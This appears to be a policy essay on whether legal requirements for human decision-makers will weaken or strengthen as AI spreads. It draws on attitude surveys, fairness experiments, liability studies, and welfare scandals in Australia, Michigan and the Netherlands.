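Unions and the fear of accidents are among the pressures that affect requirements for human decision-makers, but there are others. As AI spreads, some pressures should weaken the preference for humans and others should strengthen it. Each implies a prediction that evidence could contradict.

| Pressure | Expected effect | Prediction | What would count against it |
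|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | Weaker | People who use AI accept its decisions more readily | Use grows for years but acceptance does not |
| Changing ideas of justice | Weaker | People used to automated justice prefer consistency to discretion | Automation makes people demand more discretion |
| Cost of review | Weaker | Human requirements fail first where cases are most numerous | Governments hire reviewers as volumes grow |
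| Liability | Weaker, mainly in practice | Professionals stop overriding good software | Juries punish deference to a wrong machine just as often |
| Scandals | Stronger | Legislatures add human requirements that last | Legislatures choose other reforms, or automate more |
| Professional and labour interests | Stronger | Requirements last longest where workers are organised | Organised professions lose as often as clerks |
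| Constitutional rank | Stronger | Requirements in constitutions and treaties outlast those in statutes | Courts or governments redefine the required human |
| Public alarm about AI | Stronger | Rules tighten when worry rises | Worry rises and legislators still loosen the rules |

### Getting used to machines

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese forecasts that calls for a right to a human decision may fade, and that people may instead demand a right to a machine's decision, at least in some cases where the machine decides better. His examples come from business. The car dealer Carvana advertises how easily customers can sell a car through its app. eBay offers buyers and sellers an automated tool for settling disputes, and customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

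The forecast will come true only if people use AI, using it makes them more willing to let it decide about them, and legislators respond. The eBay example is weak evidence that use makes people more willing. Frequent traders are more likely both to have a dispute and to return to the site, and a dispute over a used camera matters much less than the loss of a benefit.

Comparisons between people who use AI more and less give the forecast modest support. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) analyses the answers of 3,915 Dutch people surveyed in March 2024. On a seven-point scale, respondents gave an average of 4.8 to the statement that more automated decision-making in healthcare would be risky, compared with 3.5 for helpful and 3.1 for fairer. Those who asked chatbots about their health more often saw slightly less risk,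 by about 0.2 points for each standard deviation of use. People who were more familiar with AI in general found automated decisions more helpful and slightly fairer, but also slightly riskier.

A single survey cannot show whether chatbots changed these people's minds or whether people who already trusted AI were more likely to use them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people with experience of automated driving features are more accepting of self-driving vehicles, but this finding has the same problem.

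Changes over time fit the forecast less well. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. They asked about seven kinds of decision, from detecting fake news to releasing prisoners. Averaged across these, the share who wanted a human to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%, while the share who would let AI decide alone went from 8% to 7%. Most people in both surveys wanted humans and AI to work together.

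By the second Swiss survey, about 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT. Baumann and colleagues compared the two samples as groups, so they could not tell whether the people who had tried it became more or less accepting. Views changed little among people with university degrees but became more critical among those with less education.

This looks more like a single jump than a continuing trend. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that opinion has not moved much since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. In Germany, *Monitor Digital Working Society* (Marcinkowski, Keller and colleagues) found that interest in AI rose during 2025 and slipped slightly in January 2026. AI use grew enormously over these years, so a strong effect of familiarity should have raised acceptance by now. Familiarity may have a weak effect that bad news about AI has cancelled out.

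The best way to find out is to follow the same people over time, as the Dutch survey does. The University of Amsterdam's *70% of Dutch people don't use generative AI* (2024) announced a plan to interview the same respondents every six months, and AlgoSoc, the research consortium behind the survey, had completed five waves by May 2026. Coglianese's forecast would gain support if people who took up chatbots between waves became more accepting than similar people who did not.

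The preference could also weaken because people come to think less of officials. A slow or careless official looks worse once people can imagine an alternative. Citizens judged human decision-makers more critically after researchers prompted them to think about AI decision-making, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*.

### What people object to in a machine judge

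Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to resist relying on algorithms even when they clearly outperform people, and "algorithm appreciation" for the opposite tendency. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that people show both, depending on the context, and that experts in a field are often the most averse. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistributing money, more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a person to make the decision, but participants rated human decisions more favourably.

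*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) has the most detailed evidence on courts. In it, 1,710 Americans read about a man who loses a claim for a refund on a camera, stays in jail before his trial, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Some read that a human had decided the case and others that an algorithm had, with both described as highly competent. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points.

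The gap between the human and the algorithm was not significantly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera, which is surprising if people mainly object to machines making grave moral judgments. In the bail experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points, and reasoning that an outsider could follow raised them by 0.30. Both raised the algorithm's ratings about as much as the human's. If the two effects add up, an algorithm with both would seem about as fair as a judge with neither.

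Chen and colleagues then estimated how much different beliefs contributed to the gap in the bail case. The belief that algorithms are less accurate accounted for 29% of it, and the belief that they are less thorough accounted for 27%. Doubts about whether the algorithm understood the defendant accounted for 12%, and doubts about whether he had a chance to speak accounted for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the experiment could not test, but they suggest that much of the preference comes from beliefs about performance, which better machines could change. If Woods is right that people are biased against machines, some of the gap will remain even after machines improve.

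Most real systems keep a person involved, and this seems to satisfy people easily. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. Some participants read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. This arrangement eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human scrutinised the recommendation only minimally. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, an experiment with 264 people, also found that participants viewed joint decisions much like human ones.

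The larger study warns of "human-washing", in which nominal human review makes a flawed system look legitimate. Its results also help explain how the law can continue to require a human decision-maker after the human has stopped making the decisions. Voters who would object if a government removed judges may not notice, or mind, if judges merely sign what the software proposes.

### Learning to want standard justice

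Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, argue that AI courts would change what people want from a court. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on a judge's moral discretion, from codified justice, which favours standardised treatment. AI suits codified justice because it is efficient and at least appears impartial. As courts adopt it, judges and the public would come to value standardisation more, which would encourage courts to adopt more AI. Re and Solow-Niederman expect the largest effect in areas such as criminal justice, where many people now consider discretion essential.

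If this is right, the preference for humans could disappear even if nobody is persuaded that it is wrong. A defendant who has only known fixed penalties might see a judge's leniency to someone else as favouritism. The profession could also change, because people who want to exercise judgment may not seek a job that consists of applying rules.

No country has used AI judges widely enough to test the theory. The redistribution experiment offers only mixed support, because participants who chose the algorithm were not mainly worried about human bias. Experience with rigid rules can also have the opposite effect. After a scandal over childcare benefits, Dutch legislators gave officials more freedom to depart from the rules.

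### Too many cases

The legal scholar Tim Wu told Andy Fitch in an interview that there are too many disputes for human judges to give each one a reasoned decision. Courts already cope through shortcuts such as plea agreements and private arbitration. Wu expects software to take the easy cases and people the hard ones, as happens when large online platforms decide which posts to remove. He thinks this could use human attention wisely, but warns that it could also become merely a way to save money.

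At the loan clerk's pace of 2.4 minutes a file, checking a day's 660,000 claims to Australia's disability scheme would take 3,300 full-time staff. At 20 minutes each, it would take 27,500. Parliament authorised automation instead. Criminal courts have far fewer cases, each with more at stake, and have kept their judges, as the theory predicts. But these courts also have constitutional protection, so cost is not the only possible explanation.

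Human review on request stays cheap only while few people ask for it, and few ask partly because many don't know they can. In an April 2025 survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*. Only 15% of those invited took part, so the true share could be quite different.

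AI may remove this limit by making it easier to complain. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes DoNotPay, a chatbot that first helped people appeal parking tickets and later offered help with many other legal problems. If chatbots wrote the requests and the share of refused applicants who ask for a person rose from 2% to 20%, a lender with 100,000 refusals a year would need about 6,700 hours of review instead of 670. The lender might then press for a law like Brazil's, which lets software carry out the review. If a legislature made lenders hire the extra reviewers instead, that would be evidence against the theory.

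### Blame for ignoring the machine

As medical software improves, a doctor who overrules it takes a legal risk. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in 2019 that malpractice law could eventually require doctors to use machine diagnosis once it clearly outperforms them. Doctors could face the same pressure without a new legal rule if juries blame them more for disagreeing with software than for following it.

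Experiments suggest that mock jurors' judgments of a radiologist depend partly on what AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people considered two hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain. Participants considered the radiologist more culpable if AI had detected the abnormality. They were less likely to find her liable if the AI had agreed with her, and telling them how often the AI was wrong also reduced the blame, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

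A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept a warning she believes is false. Another scan may take up the patient's afternoon, but if she dismisses the warning and is wrong, the patient's lawyer will show it to the jury. She will therefore override the software less often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. With very accurate software this could improve decisions overall, though she would exercise less independent judgment. Crootof expects a similar effect on judges if they face more criticism for departing from an algorithm than for following it.

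Careful review can also reduce liability. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 participants. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had breached her duty of care when she reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when she reviewed it twice, although she reached the same wrong conclusion both times. A hospital could respond by having its radiologists read every scan twice, which would strengthen human judgment but cost more.

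Participants in these studies judged short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. The studies are also better evidence about what doctors will do than about what the law will require. A software company may want the law to keep a doctor involved in decisions, because an injured patient can then sue the doctor.

### Three scandals

A scandal should strengthen the preference for humans if the public blames the harm on the lack of a human decision-maker, legislators respond by requiring one, and the requirement outlasts the news coverage. Three well-known scandals over automated accusations of fraud or debt test this.

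Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first six months of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits. The scheme treated him as earning A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including those when he earned nothing, so he appeared to owe money and had to prove that he did not. The government abandoned the method in 2019 and later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars.

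The 2023 royal commission recommended that any new framework include plain-language explanations, a clear route to review, and independent scrutiny of algorithms, but it did not ask for a human decision in every case. Parliament has not enacted such a framework, and has since authorised automated decisions about disability support. Australia is therefore evidence against the theory, although Kate Chaney's bill could still change that.

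Michigan began requiring human judgment in unemployment fraud findings after an automated system failed. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, often without any employee looking at the case. People who did not answer an online questionnaire in time could be found to have committed fraud and charged a penalty of four times the disputed amount. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated findings and reversed 93% of them. The legislature then amended the unemployment statute so that the agency may no longer find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently conclude that the person acted wilfully.

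In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, and sometimes demanded a whole year's payments back because of a small mistake. A risk model that used nationality helped choose which applications to check, but officials did the checking, and for years the courts upheld their strict reading of the law. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The reforms included a clause that lets officials make exceptions in hardship cases, a public register of algorithms, and a new unit at the data protection authority to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. A new requirement for human involvement would have made little sense, since people had been involved throughout.

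Of the three scandals, only Michigan's produced a clear requirement for human involvement. This may be because it was easy to identify the person missing from the process, and because fraud depends on intent, which a mismatch between two records cannot prove. The Dutch and Australian scandals had more to do with unlawful or unduly harsh rules, and a clerk applying those rules would have caused much of the same harm.

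### Professions and constitutions

Organised professions have an interest in keeping requirements that a human decide, the money to lobby for them, and expertise that legislators need. If the theory is right, such requirements should last longer in medicine and aviation than in benefits offices, and so far they mostly have. Growing use of AI could strengthen this pressure by giving more professions a reason to organise, or weaken it, because a profession that loses members to automation loses fees and votes. Organisation does not guarantee success, as the flight engineers and Utah's medical board found.

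A requirement for a human decision-maker should be more secure in a constitution, because a simple majority cannot repeal it there. The British Parliament could lift the ban in Article 22 by passing an ordinary act. The French parliament could not so easily let self-revising algorithms decide individual cases alone, because the Constitutional Council has ruled that out. Some older constitutions also presuppose human judges. The US Constitution, for example, lets federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour" and guarantees them a salary.

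A rule's legal rank protects it less when governments can change what its words mean, as the parties to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic did with its requirement for a driver. A constitutional court could similarly decide that a judge who supervises software still exercises judicial power. A court striking down a popular and accurate automated system solely because no human had made the decision would be stronger evidence for the theory.

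### Alarm about AI

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", that would include human oversight.

Such alarm could strengthen the preference for human decision-makers if people who fear losing control of AI also want a person to decide their loan or benefit claim. In the Swiss surveys, demand for purely human decisions rose as news coverage of AI grew, which is consistent with this explanation. But the surveys don't show whether the rise came from fear of powerful AI or from something else, such as disappointment with chatbots that gave wrong answers.

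British law has so far moved in the other direction. The UK lifted its general ban on solely automated decisions less than ten months before Burnham's call. The two positions are compatible, because a government can let an AI system decide millions of cases and still keep control of it through supervisors who can shut it down. Alarm of this kind is therefore more likely to produce duties of human oversight than a requirement that a person take part in each decision. The theory would gain support if the Manchester Compact, or a British AI law that followed it, also gave individuals a stronger right to a human decision.

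### What lock-in preserves

Crootof uses the term technological–legal lock-in for the way rules become harder to change once an agency or court has written them into software. Lock-in is not a reason to expect the preference for humans to last, though it is easily mistaken for one.

Judge-made law normally changes gradually, as judges meet new situations, read new arguments and adjust how they apply old rules, and as younger judges with different views replace those who retire. Software changes only when an agency decides to update it, pays for the work and overcomes resistance from suppliers and others who benefit from the existing version. Systems that learn from past cases also tend to repeat past decisions unless someone retrains them. Few people campaign to change the rules inside the software because most people can't see them.

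Suppose the designers of the housing agency's software listed hospital stays as an acceptable excuse for a late form but did not think of caring for a sick parent. A human official might begin to accept caring for a parent as an excuse as attitudes to family care changed, and others might follow. The software would keep rejecting it until someone amended the list. This lock-in would occur even if an official signed each decision.

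Lock-in could preserve a human role only if the designers built one in. If the software cannot issue a letter until an official clicks "approve", that step may remain for years because nobody wants to pay to remove it. For the same reason, it will be hard to give the official more time or a screen that shows the evidence. Lock-in may also make it harder to return to human decisions, because the agency will have lost the staff who knew how to make them.

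To reduce the problem, Crootof recommends regular retraining, planned replacement and a separate budget for both, and cites Volokh's proposal to replace AI judges every three years. Newer systems may be easier to change than those she had in mind in 2019. An agency that uses a language model might add an excuse by editing a sentence in the model's instructions, although it would still need to test whether the model applied the change correctly. If updates become that easy, the legal rules in the software could change faster than judges ever changed the law, which would raise the question of who has the authority to edit the instructions.
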